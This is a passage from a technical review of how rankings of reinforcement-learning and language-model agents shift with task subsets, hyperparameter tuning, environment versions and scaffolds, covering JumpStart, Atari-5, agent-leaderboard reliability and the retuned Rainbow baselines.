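| Adroit (robot hand) | 12 | DT | 0.605 | 0.570 |
| Kitchen (robot arm) | 3 | ACT | 2.129 | 0.161 |
| PointMaze (moving point in a maze) | 8 | BCQ | 0.183 | 0.283 |
| MuJoCo (running, balancing, pushing) | 28 | IQL | 1.035 | 1.017 |

Almost half of the datasets are in the MuJoCo collection, where the strongest algorithms score almost the same. ACT, BCQ and five others have IQMs there between 1.017 and 1.035, a range well within the uncertainty. The winner on a random subset therefore probably depends a lot on how many of its datasets come from the other four collections.

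BCQ scores higher than ACT on 22 of the 57 datasets, and the two tie on two more. If agents were ranked by the ordinary mean, BCQ would be ahead on the full suite by 0.015. That lead comes from one dataset, recorded from a half-trained agent balancing a pole on a cart, where BCQ scores 11.13 and ACT scores 1.50. Without that dataset, ACT's mean is 0.16 higher than BCQ's.

### How overlap flatters the agreement

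Each of these subsets is compared with a suite that contains it. A subset of 20 datasets makes up more than a third of the full 57, so the two rankings are partly based on the same scores. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence of how the algorithms would rank on new tasks.

The formula for random subsets given earlier matches all five rates to within about one percentage point if the winner's average lead is 0.19 times the standard deviation of the differences. With the same ratio but no overlap, the formula predicts a different winner 27% of the time for 10 datasets, 20% for 20 and 17% for 25. These figures are rough because the formula describes two agents compared by their means, but they suggest that overlap matters most for the larger subsets.

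The 57 datasets also aren't independent, because they come from only 30 families of environments. The three Hopper datasets, for example, record the same agent after 1, 4 and 25 million training steps. The PointMaze datasets come in pairs that differ only in whether the agent is rewarded just for reaching the goal or also for getting closer to it. When a random subset leaves out one dataset, it often includes a closely related one. Drawing whole environments instead of single datasets would probably have produced more reversals.

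### Rankings from separate groups of datasets

Groups with no datasets in common give a stricter test. JumpStart includes one, in which the team sorted the 57 datasets by who or what produced the recordings:

- Human control: 7 datasets.
- Agents trained by reinforcement learning: 32 datasets.
- A trained agent combined with a route planner: 6 datasets.
- Scripted controllers: 8 datasets.
- Agents that imitate other recordings, called clones: 4 datasets.

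The team ranked the algorithms within each group and compared every pair of rankings. Kendall's tau averaged 0.17 when the rankings used the IQM and 0.16 when they used the optimality gap. Rankings from random groups of the same sizes agreed somewhat more, with a tau of about 0.26. Without ties, a tau of 0.17 means that two rankings put about 58% of the pairs of algorithms in the same order, and 0.26 means 63%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

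The team concluded that rankings transfer poorly between sources of data, but the source is closely tied to the task. All eight scripted datasets come from PointMaze, and all six route-planner datasets come from AntMaze. The reinforcement-learning group consists of the 28 MuJoCo datasets and four from Adroit. Low agreement between these groups could therefore be due to the tasks, the source of the data or both.

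Adroit is the only collection with recordings from several sources for the same task. When a robot hand has to open a door, DT scores 1.23 and ACT 0.06 on the recordings that involve a clone, but DT scores 0.04 and ACT 0.52 on the human recordings. The data can reverse the ranking of two algorithms even when the task stays the same, although a single example doesn't show how common this is.

Moving from the robot tasks to Atari changes the order more. BCQ, the best algorithm on PointMaze, has an IQM of 0.05 on Atari, the lowest of the five algorithms tested there. CQL, which deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions, is last on the robot tasks but third on Atari.

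BCP, a simple method that imitates only the better recordings, ranks first on Atari. Its IQM is 0.99, compared with 0.95 for BC, which imitates all of them. BCP scores higher on 24 of the 52 games, BC scores higher on 20, and they tie on eight. The team didn't repeat the subset experiment on Atari, but with results this close, BC would rank ahead of BCP on many subsets.

### Tuning can change the order too

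The ranking on a fixed set of tasks also depends on how many hyperparameter settings the researchers try. On the robot tasks, scores improved mostly within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking took longer to approach its final order. A study that stops there may tune its algorithms well and still rank them differently than a longer search would. On Atari, the ranking changed little after the first 10 to 25 settings, even though scores kept rising.

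The choice of settings usually mattered more than luck in training. For 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset that the team checked, scores varied more between settings than between repeated runs with the same settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Repeating runs therefore can't make up for trying too few settings.

Tuning also reversed a published order. The team ran the original software for several algorithms, using the recommended settings or those from the most similar published dataset. With these settings, BCQ ranked above IQL, which learns the value of actions without evaluating any that are missing from the recordings, on the 49 datasets the team could compare. After full tuning, IQL ranked above BCQ on both the IQM and the optimality gap.

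The gains from tuning were large compared with the differences between the leading algorithms. In a test of six algorithms on 25 environments, the interquartile mean (IQM) score was 0.47 with a software library's default settings and 0.93 with full tuning. Settings based on what had worked in other environments raised the score to 0.70, about half the gain from full tuning, without any tuning on the new task.

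Some of the reversals between subsets may be due to noise in the scores. To check this, the team picked one near-best setting for each algorithm and dataset and trained it five more times. On the robot tasks, the new ranking had a tau of 0.94 with the original under the IQM and 0.83 under the optimality gap, so a few pairs of algorithms changed places even though the datasets were the same.

### Single Atari games against the whole suite

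Five years earlier, Dehghani and colleagues had used published results to rank seven offline agents on each of 46 Atari games. They compared each game's ranking with the ranking by median human-normalised score over all the games. Tau averaged about 0.49. Seven agents form 21 pairs, so a typical game put about 16 pairs in the same order as the full suite and five in the opposite order. For nine simulated control tasks, where the overall ranking used the mean instead of the median, tau averaged about 0.54.

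The study used offline agents because luck in training affects their results less, which makes the effect of the tasks easier to see. But an average tau doesn't show how often the winner changed. A game can reverse five pairs of agents near the bottom of the ranking and leave first place unchanged, or it can reverse five pairs by moving the best agent to sixth, and tau is the same in both cases.

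A set of five or 26 games should usually agree better with the full suite than a single game does, because averaging cancels some of the differences between games. The figure of 0.49 is therefore best read as a measure of how varied the games are, and it doesn't show that half of all Atari comparisons are unreliable.

The same pattern appeared with images. Dehghani and colleagues tested 32 models on 19 image tasks. The average tau between single tasks and the overall score was about 0.60, and tau was negative for some tasks. The tasks fall into three categories (everyday photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and questions about the layout of a scene), and each category had a different winner.

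### Two versions of the same robot

A benchmark's name may not identify the task precisely enough to determine the winner. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared algorithms on two common versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards without falling over. One version belongs to OpenAI Gym and the other to the DeepMind Control suite. They use the same physics simulator but differ in three ways:

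- The DeepMind robot has an extra joint in its torso.
- Its reward at each step is always between 0 and 1, while Gym combines a bonus for staying upright, a bonus for speed and a small penalty for effort.
- Gym ends the episode when the robot falls. In the DeepMind version, the robot stays on the ground without reward until 1,000 steps have passed.

Three algorithms were each trained 30 times on the Gym version and 30 times on the DeepMind version. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of the environment. MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better on the Gym version, but on the DeepMind version they earned no reward, while SAC made some progress. With 30 runs per algorithm, luck in training is unlikely to explain the difference.

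The standard Gym version ends an episode when the agent falls, which seemed a plausible cause, so the team also tested a Gym version that continues after a fall. MBPO struggled there, but SAC and ALM scored about the same as before, so this difference can't explain ALM's failure on the DeepMind version. Model-based learning in general can't explain it either, since TD-MPC2 is also model-based and does well on the DeepMind version.

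Researchers originally presented all of these algorithms with results from the Gym version, so the designs or settings may suit that version particularly well. Even so, the results show that "better at Hopper" is an incomplete claim without the version.

Changing the version can also change what an algorithm learns. Voelcker and colleagues tested DIAYN, which gets no reward from the task and instead learns behaviours that are easy to tell apart. It had learned various ways of moving on the Gym version, but on the DeepMind version it learned to fall into different fixed poses, which are just as easy to distinguish.

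### Atari games with small changes

A small change to an Atari game can also change how agents rank. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tests agents on 32 modified versions of 17 games, most of them meant to be no harder for people than the originals. The agents had trained only on the original games. The published analysis focuses on how far their scores fell, but a table of scores for every version also shows how their order changed.

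The table covers up to six agents per game: DQN, two of its variants (M-DQN and i-DQN), C51, PPO and IMPALA. PPO and IMPALA directly adjust how they choose actions instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. On 17 of the 32 modified versions, the agent with the highest score was different from the one on the original game, and on 14 it was the same. On the remaining version, Bank Heist with extra police cars, every agent scored zero.

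Many of these changes mean little, because the leading agents were almost tied or the scores collapsed. In Freeway, for example, M-DQN scored 34 and IMPALA 33 on the original game, so almost any change could have put IMPALA first. In eight of the 17 cases, the 95% intervals of the old and new leaders don't overlap on either version. The next table shows four of these eight and, in the last row, a more extreme case that doesn't meet this condition.

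| Game | Change | Scores on the original | Scores after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | paddle and ball are red | PPO 391, IMPALA 303 | PPO 4, IMPALA 76 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | a different maze | PPO 7,225, M-DQN 3,961 | PPO 357, M-DQN 1,412 |
| Pong | opponent stops moving after it returns the ball | M-DQN 20, IMPALA 9 | M-DQN −16, IMPALA 6 |
| Seaquest | no enemies | C51 123,623, M-DQN 18,170 | C51 0, M-DQN 1,392 |
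| Asterix | version called "obelix" | DQN 10,212, IMPALA 3,543 | DQN 3,812, IMPALA 240,218 |

In Asterix, DQN goes from first to last and IMPALA from last to first. Tau between the two orders is −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of agents reverse. However, the intervals for DQN and IMPALA overlap on the original game, so their starting order is uncertain. All the intervals come from only 30 test episodes with three seeds, which is weak evidence of how newly trained agents would compare.

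Unlike the comparisons between subsets, this experiment tests which trained agent copes best with an unexpected change, because the agents weren't trained on the modified games. An algorithm that does badly on red Breakout might learn it easily if trained on it. IMPALA came first in nine of the 17 cases and seems more robust than the others, perhaps because it uses a more complex network.

### Leaderboards of language-model agents

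The winner among language models also depends on the choice of tasks. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight tests of language understanding, and recalculated the ranking for every possible subset of the tests. The 70 possible sets of four tests gave six different winners and almost 60 different versions of the top three.

Six models each won at least one of the 70 subsets, but one of them could have won 65 and the other five one each, so the number of winners doesn't measure how often the winner changed. Many of the models were also variants of the same design, so small differences in score could easily reorder them. The JumpStart percentages are more informative because they measure how often the overall winner lost.

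*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies newer leaderboards, on which language models carry out tasks such as fixing software, using websites and reproducing scientific results. To do this, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and turns its output into actions. The main data are 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, made with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

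The team didn't draw subsets and count winners. They used a statistical model to split the variation in results into parts, such as lasting differences between models, differences that appear only on certain tasks and differences that appear only with certain scaffolds. From these parts, they estimated the reliability of a ranking. For one benchmark with n tasks and a scaffolds,

reliability = M / (M + S/a + T/n + R/(a × n))

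M is the variance from lasting differences between models, S is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, T is the variance from models suiting some tasks better than others, and R is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means the scores reflect only lasting differences between models, and 0 means they don't reflect those differences at all.

More tasks shrink T/n and R/(a × n) but leave S/a unchanged. If a model leads because it works well with the one scaffold in use, testing it on another thousand tasks only confirms that lead. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the estimated reliability is 0.148 and would rise to only 0.153 with unlimited tasks. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks.

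Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model with a particular scaffold, are much more reliable than rankings of models alone. Their reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for models. If scores follow a bell curve, the ranking puts 92–98% of pairs of systems in the right order but only 63–87% of pairs of models. A leaderboard can therefore help people choose a system even if it doesn't reliably show which model is better.

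Ranking models across many kinds of work adds another source of variation, because some models do especially well on one benchmark. Adding more tasks from that benchmark can't average this out. The next table applies the formula for several benchmarks to Hardy and colleagues' published variances. The number of tasks is the total across all benchmarks, and every model attempts each task once with every scaffold.

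| Total tasks | One benchmark, one scaffold | Nine benchmarks, one scaffold | Nine benchmarks, three scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 45 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 90 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 450 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Nine tasks from nine different benchmarks give a more reliable ranking than any number of tasks from one. With one scaffold, going beyond about 90 tasks improves reliability little in either case. The setup in the third column requires three times as many attempts as the one in the second, but it raises the limit on reliability, which adding tasks can't do.

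This also explains why larger subsets helped in the offline experiment. A randomly added dataset often came from a new environment, while a task added to an agent benchmark usually resembles the ones already in it.

Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks can also save money. The full set of attempts cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144.

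The estimates for scaffolds are the least certain part of the study, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds and 11 of the 13 appeared on just one benchmark. Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If they are close in ability, M is small and reliability is low, even on a well-designed benchmark.

A comparison with four outside benchmarks gives the method some support. Ranking models by the estimated lasting differences agreed better with each benchmark than ranking them by plain average scores, with an average tau of 0.79 compared with 0.46. But three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the improvement wasn't statistically clear on any single benchmark.

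## Can a few well-chosen games stand in for the whole suite?

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, about a quarter of the random ten-dataset subsets had a different winner from the full suite. A carefully chosen subset should do better. Castro names Atari-5 as an attempt at this, a set of five games that Aitchison and colleagues selected to predict an agent's median score over the standard 57 with less than a tenth of the computation. Atari-5 usually ranks two agents correctly when their medians are far apart, but not reliably when they are close.

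### Searching 3.8 million subsets

The search for the five games worked as follows:

1. Collect published scores. The team started with 116 algorithms, mostly from Papers with Code, and kept the 62 that had results on at least 40 games. (One of the 62 is the human reference player.) They dropped the game Surround because too few algorithms had scores for it.
2. Convert each human-normalised score x, in per cent, to log₁₀(1 + x), and count anything below random play as 0. Without this step, a few enormous scores would dominate the fit.
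3. Take a set of five games and fit a linear regression, which finds the five weights that best predict the logarithm of each algorithm's median. Discard the set if any weight is negative.
4. Measure the error by cross-validation. This means splitting the algorithms into ten groups, fitting the weights on nine of them, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every group has been the test group once.
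5. Do this for every possible set of five and keep the one with the lowest error.

The remaining 56 games can form 3,819,816 different sets of five, and the search took about an hour on a 12-core computer. The next table lists the winning five games with their published weights and applies the weights to the no-op scores of DQN and Rainbow.

| Game | Weight | DQN | Rainbow | DQN, log | Rainbow, log |
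|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 0.382 | 79% | 171% | 1.90 | 2.24 |
| Double Dunk | 0.068 | 556% | 849% | 2.75 | 2.93 |
| Name This Game | 0.311 | 103% | 188% | 2.02 | 2.28 |
| Phoenix | 0.124 | 119% | 1,663% | 2.08 | 3.22 |
| Q\*bert | 0.081 | 97% | 253% | 1.99 | 2.41 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | | 1.96 | 2.35 |

Reversing the logarithm turns these sums into Atari-5 scores of 90% for DQN and 225% for Rainbow. Their published medians are 79% and 223%, so the estimate is too high for DQN and almost exact for Rainbow, and it ranks the two correctly. Rainbow's score at Phoenix is 14 times DQN's, but because of the logarithm and Phoenix's small weight, this raises its Atari-5 score by only about 39%. Under the ordinary mean, Phoenix alone was enough to change which agent won a five-game set.

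The same method produced smaller and larger sets. R² is the share of variation in the log medians that the prediction accounts for. The last column gives the approximate average error in the predicted median. The 2022 preprint and the 2023 conference version have the same figures.

| Games | R² | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Battle Zone, Name This Game, Phoenix | 0.976 | 13.7% |
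| Atari-5 | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-5 plus Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master and River Raid | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| The seven games from the 2013 DQN paper | 0.756 | 38.9% |

Name This Game alone predicts the suite's median score better than the seven DQN games combined. Its normalised score is close to the median even without a weight. Three separate games (Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge) are set aside for tuning, so that researchers don't have to tune on the games they report.

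For agents as computationally demanding as Rainbow, one run on all 57 games takes about as much compute as 11 runs on each of the five. The extra runs reduce the effect of luck in training, but not the error from predicting scores on 57 games from scores on five.

### What a subset score can and can't guarantee

The first proposition in the Atari-5 paper is that no score based on a subset of the games can reflect every improvement. This follows because two agents may differ only on a game that the subset leaves out, and they then get the same subset score, whatever formula combines the game scores.

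The second proposition is that if no weight is negative, an agent that scores at least as high as another on every game also has at least as high a weighted total. Taking logarithms of the scores first doesn't change this, because a higher score never has a lower logarithm. With a negative weight, an agent could improve at one game, stay the same at all the others and end up with a lower total, so step 3 discards any set with a negative weight.

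If one agent beats another on every game, any subset of games will rank them in the same order as the full suite, but few of the comparisons that researchers argue about are this clear. Even Rainbow, which beats DQN on most games, trails it on four of the 54 with published scores. When each agent leads on some games, whether a subset preserves their order depends on how well its games predict results on the others.

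### Games that rise and fall together

Five games can predict the median because scores on many Atari games are strongly correlated across algorithms. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man are the most strongly correlated pair, and games of the same genre often cluster. Aitchison and colleagues also used the five games to predict the log score on each of the other games. These predictions accounted for 71.5% of the overall variance in log scores, and R² was above 0.8 for 17 games. With the ten-game set, the overall share rose to 80.0%.

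Algorithms that do well at certain other games, by contrast, tend to do worse at Skiing. Its correlation is −0.55 with Frostbite, −0.51 with both Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, and −0.50 with River Raid. In Skiing, the player gets no score until the end of a run, and an agent can easily settle for racing downhill and ignoring the penalties for missed flags.

Atari-5 also poorly predicts scores on the hard-exploration games, since many algorithms do no better on them than random play. The fitted formula for Montezuma's Revenge gives Name This Game a weight of −1.16, so an agent that improved only at Name This Game would get a lower predicted score on Montezuma's Revenge. Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing hard-exploration games separately when they matter to the research.

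The search tends to pick games that help predict the median, and games where weaker agents often win predict it poorly. With no-op starts, DQN scores higher than Rainbow on Bowling, Robotank, Tennis and Venture. All four are among the 13 games that predict the median worst on their own, and none is in Atari-5. Selecting games this way makes the ranking look more stable partly because it leaves out games where agents rank differently.

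### How far apart two agents need to be

Atari-5 can reverse the order of two agents even when its estimates of their full-suite medians are fairly accurate. IQN has a median of 237% on the full suite and Rainbow 227%, but their Atari-5 scores are 215% and 225%. Luck in training makes the medians uncertain too, so it isn't clear which order is right.

To estimate how often this would happen, we can assume that the errors for two agents are independent and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. An average error of 10.4% then gives the ratio of their estimates a standard deviation of about 18%.

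| Lead in the true median | Chance that Atari-5 reverses the order |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 1% |

Small leads are common. If we sort the 62 entries by median, 50 of the 61 neighbouring pairs are less than 10% apart. R² can still be 0.984 despite these small gaps because the medians range from 53% to 2,041%, and most of the variation is between weak and strong algorithms.

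The calculation may be too pessimistic for agents tested in the same study, because their errors often go in the same direction. The Atari-5 paper's case study is an example. To avoid picking a favourable case, the team took the first paper they found from the AAAI-22 conference with enough Atari results. That paper introduced an agent called C2D and compared it with three others.

| Agent | Median | Atari-5 |
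|---|---|---|
| C51 | 109% | 96% |
| IQN | 129% | 95% |
| C2D | 133% | 111% |
| Rainbow | 147% | 118% |

All four estimates are too low, by 19% on average. When scores are measured relative to Rainbow's, the average error falls to 6.7%, but the estimates still rank C51 above IQN, even though IQN's actual median is 18% higher. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the results wouldn't have changed materially, because C2D still beats C51 and IQN and loses to Rainbow. That is true of the claims about C2D, but the result does change for a reader choosing between C51 and IQN.

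### Old algorithms and new agents

The team selected the five games using results from existing algorithms, and a new agent may have a different pattern of strengths. There are two reasons to expect larger errors on new agents. The team chose the set with the lowest cross-validation error out of millions, so that low error is probably partly luck. The data also include several versions of the same algorithm, so an algorithm in the test group often had a close variant among those used to fit the weights.

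In one test, Atari-5 did fairly well on Go-Explore, an agent that wasn't in the data. It estimated a median of 1,620%, which was 12% above the true median of 1,446%. Go-Explore's episodes could last almost four times as long as those of the other algorithms, which changes the best strategy in some games. Despite the fairly good result, the team advises against using Atari-5 when the game settings differ.

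Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, apply an approach like that of Atari-5 to language models. They select a few test questions and fit a regression that predicts a new model's full score. Their method beat earlier ones on most tests when the new models resembled the old ones, but it tended to score the best models too low and the worst too high. They warn against using such a subset for models much stronger or weaker than those used to choose it, because these models might pass or fail every selected question.

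When the methods were fitted on weaker models and tested on the top 30%, the best one averaged the new model's scores on a random sample of questions, then adjusted that average if the older models' results suggested that the sample was easier or harder than the remaining questions. A random sample doesn't depend on which questions used to separate the older models, so it can't go out of date in the same way. However, a random sample of only five Atari games would give a very noisy estimate.

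More data on old systems may not help much in predicting a new system's scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested predictions for 27 language models. Each prediction used only data from models released earlier, plus one, five or ten of the new model's own benchmark scores. A few of the new model's scores improved the predictions more than extra old models did.

### Choosing tasks for language-model agents

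*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compares ways of choosing tasks on eight benchmarks. It proposes keeping only the tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. A task that every agent solves or every agent fails can't separate two agents. If the chance of success is p, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%.

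The table compares this mid-range rule with random selection and with a greedy search, which adds one task at a time to predict the full score as well as possible. The greedy search is closest to the method behind Atari-5. The figures are Spearman correlations between the subset's ranking and the full ranking. Like Kendall's tau, they run from −1 to 1, but they are usually higher for the same two rankings.

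| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Mid-range | Greedy | Random, average | Random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 77 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SWE-bench | 20 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| USACO | 81 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| TAU-bench | 27 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| CoreBench | 14 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
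| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

A random draw can do badly even when it keeps many tasks. One draw of 86 tasks from Online Mind2Web had a correlation of only 0.54, and one draw of four from SciCode had a slightly negative correlation. These are the worst results from at least 100 draws per test, so a typical draw does much better. Averages are a fairer comparison, and on average the mid-range rule clearly beats random draws on Online Mind2Web and CoreBench but has almost no advantage on Terminal-Bench or GAIA.

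On five of the eight benchmarks, the greedy search did worse than the average random draw. Ndzomga attributes the poor results to overfitting, where a search picks up patterns that hold only for the agents it has seen. The search did best on Terminal-Bench, which has results for 101 agents, compared with 13 to 38 on the other benchmarks. Atari-5 is in between, with 62 algorithms. Unlike the Atari-5 search, this study chose the tasks again for each test without using the test agents' results, so it is a stricter check.

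Predicted rankings held up better than predicted scores. When the test agents used unfamiliar scaffolds (the software around the model), the best methods still had an average rank correlation of 0.92, while R² for the scores fell to 0.65. If every agent's estimate is too low by a similar amount, the scores are wrong but the order is unchanged, as mostly happened in the Atari-5 case study.

The mid-range rule shares a weakness with Atari-5. It drops the hardest tasks, where a much stronger new agent would stand out. Ndzomga found that the selected tasks became less useful as agents improved, and a sudden jump in ability can make a selection obsolete. Ndzomga proposes running the full benchmark occasionally and choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75.

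The share of tasks needed also varies a lot between benchmarks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They looked for the smallest set of tasks that kept a rank correlation of at least 0.95 for agents not used to choose the tasks. OSWorld required 50 of its 295 tasks, while its successor, OSWorld2, required 52 of 63.

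Even a correlation above 0.95 doesn't guarantee the right winner. The OSWorld test used nine agents and reached 0.983, which corresponds to one swap between adjacent agents in the ranking. Three separate swaps of this kind would still give 0.95, and one of them could be between the top two.

The 50 tasks already leave little room to compare the strongest agents. GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't among the nine, got full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs at the low reasoning setting, and never got full credit on six others. At its highest setting it scores 91.6%, the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash. The full OSWorld is probably almost as easy for these agents, so the problem may be the benchmark rather than the choice of tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues note that their subsets may need rechecking as agents improve.

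### Choosing tasks without past scores

Selecting tasks by their own properties can avoid dependence on old algorithms. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) described each dataset by measurable features and chose datasets that differed as much as possible. For programs that classify time series, such as sensor readings, five of 112 datasets were enough for an average rank correlation of 0.95.

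For recommender systems, the same approach was hardly better than random selection, and random selection did best on rank correlation. A typical method needed 15 of the 30 datasets to reach an average rank correlation of 0.90. The approach works only if models rank similarly on datasets with similar features. Applying it to Atari would require game features that predict which agents do well. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man show that similar rules can be one such feature.

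In *SELECTOR*, Cenikj, Lang and colleagues (2022) applied a related method to optimisation algorithms, which search for the lowest value of a function. They compared three algorithms on five standard suites. RSPSO was best on two suites and DE on a third, while the other two showed no significant differences. The team then grouped all 222 problems by their features and took one from each group. Repeated selections gave nearly the same statistical result each time.

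Consistent results aren't necessarily more accurate, though. On all 222 problems, RSPSO was significantly better than both other algorithms, but on the selected sets it was significantly better than only one. A set of about 20 problems has less power to detect a difference, so results from such sets can be consistent because they repeatedly fail to show one. The full collection is also weighted toward one large group of similar problems, which contains 190 of the 222.

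### Is the median the right target?

Atari-5 has the same weaknesses as the median it predicts, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't reveal an agent's failures on its weakest games. The medians used to fit the weights are also noisy, and several come from fewer than 50 of the 57 games.

The search method works with any other target, such as the mean or the number of games on which an agent reaches human level. The search could select different games for a different target, so a subset chosen to predict the median may poorly predict how agents rank on another measure. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that their ten-game set could approximate other measures, but they didn't search for the best games for each one.

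The Atari-5 search minimises the error for each algorithm separately, so a 10% error counts the same whether the nearest competitor is 2% or 200% away. For comparing two agents, the difference between their scores would be a more direct target. Penalising wrongly ordered pairs would come closer to what researchers want from a ranking, but the search would still be fitted to past algorithms, and researchers would still have to assume that the order on the full suite is the one worth preserving.

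## Could reversals come from tuning and test settings instead of the games?

The ranking of agents on the full suite, which Atari-5 tries to preserve, also depends on how researchers tuned and tested each agent. An agent is a learning algorithm plus its hyperparameters, and researchers usually pick hyperparameters that do well on particular games. If the agent ranks lower on other games, the scores alone don't show whether the algorithm is weaker there or the hyperparameters don't suit those games.

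The next table gives invented mean scores for two algorithms, each run with two groups of settings. Settings 1 work best on the first set of games and settings 2 on the second.

| Algorithm and settings | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A, settings 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A, settings 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B, settings 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B, settings 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If one team tuned A on the first set and another tuned B on the second, a paper would compare the first row with the last. A would lead by 0.2 on the first set and trail by 0.3 on the second. But with the same settings for both algorithms, A leads by 0.1 on both sets, so the reversal comes entirely from tuning.

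Castro's comparison of DQN and Rainbow uses scores from the same runs for every subset of games, so a change in the test rules can't explain why the winner differs between subsets. Settings that suit some games better than others might explain it. When the scores come from different papers, the agents may differ in both tuning and test rules.

### SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow

SimPLe, the agent introduced with Atari 100k, trains a neural network to predict the next screen and reward, then practises inside this simulation. In March 2019, Kaiser and colleagues reported that it learned faster than a "highly tuned" Rainbow on almost all of the 26 games. On more than half of them, Rainbow needed at least twice as much play to match SimPLe's score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as much.

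The team had tuned Rainbow only on Pong, in runs of a million steps, ten times as long as the test. They ended up with several of Rainbow's usual values, with learning starting after 20,000 steps and the network then updating every fourth step. That allows only about 20,000 updates in 100,000 steps, so the settings suited a much longer test. Even on Pong, Rainbow scored −19.5 with these settings after 100,000 steps, barely better than random play (−20.4), but 19.9 after 500,000.

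Three months later, *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) kept Rainbow's algorithm but changed its settings. The resulting agent, Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), starts learning after 1,600 steps and updates at every step, which gives about 98,400 updates. It also counts 20 steps of real rewards instead of three, and has a smaller network and a higher learning rate. The paper reports that, without exhaustive tuning, DER beat SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games (the paper's table of scores shows 16) and had a median about 25% higher.

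Further tests suggest that the number of updates mattered most. Going back to an update every fourth step hurt DER more than cutting the steps of real rewards from 20 to five. Updating every fourth step with four times as many memories per update was also significantly worse than updating at every step.

Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, made a similar change to Rainbow. The resulting version, OTRainbow, makes eight updates per step, 32 times the usual rate. It beat the SimPLe paper's version of Rainbow on every game and beat SimPLe itself on 13 of 26. Kielak also tested Episodic Backward Update, a method that had beaten DQN on 20 of 25 games. When DQN could also update at every step, the method won on only 14.

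SimPLe had also improved by then. In a later version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues reported that it tied with each of the two retuned Rainbows, with SimPLe ahead on 13 games and Rainbow ahead on 13. The next table gives aggregate scores calculated from the published results, using the same human and random scores for every agent.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, as tuned for the SimPLe paper | 0.10 | 0.03 |
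| SimPLe, first version | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| SimPLe, later version | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| DER | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| OTRainbow | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The mean and the median rank the last four agents in opposite orders, so whether DER overtook SimPLe depends on which one is used. Agarwal and colleagues' repeated runs cast doubt on OTRainbow's lead over DER in the median. The effect of retuning is clearer. DER's median is about five times that of the Rainbow in the original comparison, though both use the same algorithm on the same games.

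The choice of games still matters after retuning. The later SimPLe beats DER at Pong by 12.8 to −19.3 and at Crazy Climber by 62,584 to 16,185, while DER wins at Freeway by 27.9 to 16.7 and at Hero by 6,857 to 2,657. Kielak argues that SimPLe's advantage came from extra updates rather than its learned model. The results support this explanation of the overall lead, but SimPLe's large wins on particular games may still come partly from the model.

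### Do the best settings carry over?

The DER case prompted a much larger study of how well settings transfer. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) varied 12 hyperparameters of DER and DrQ(ε), one at a time, on the 26 games of Atari 100k. They trained the agents for 100,000 steps and for 40 million frames, 100 times as long. They ran each combination five times, for a total of about 108,000 runs.

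For each hyperparameter, the team ranked the values they had tried and checked whether the ranking changed between agents, training lengths or games. Values with overlapping results received averaged ranks. The team then calculated a consistency score, called THC:

THC = average over the values of (highest rank − lowest rank) / (number of values − 1)

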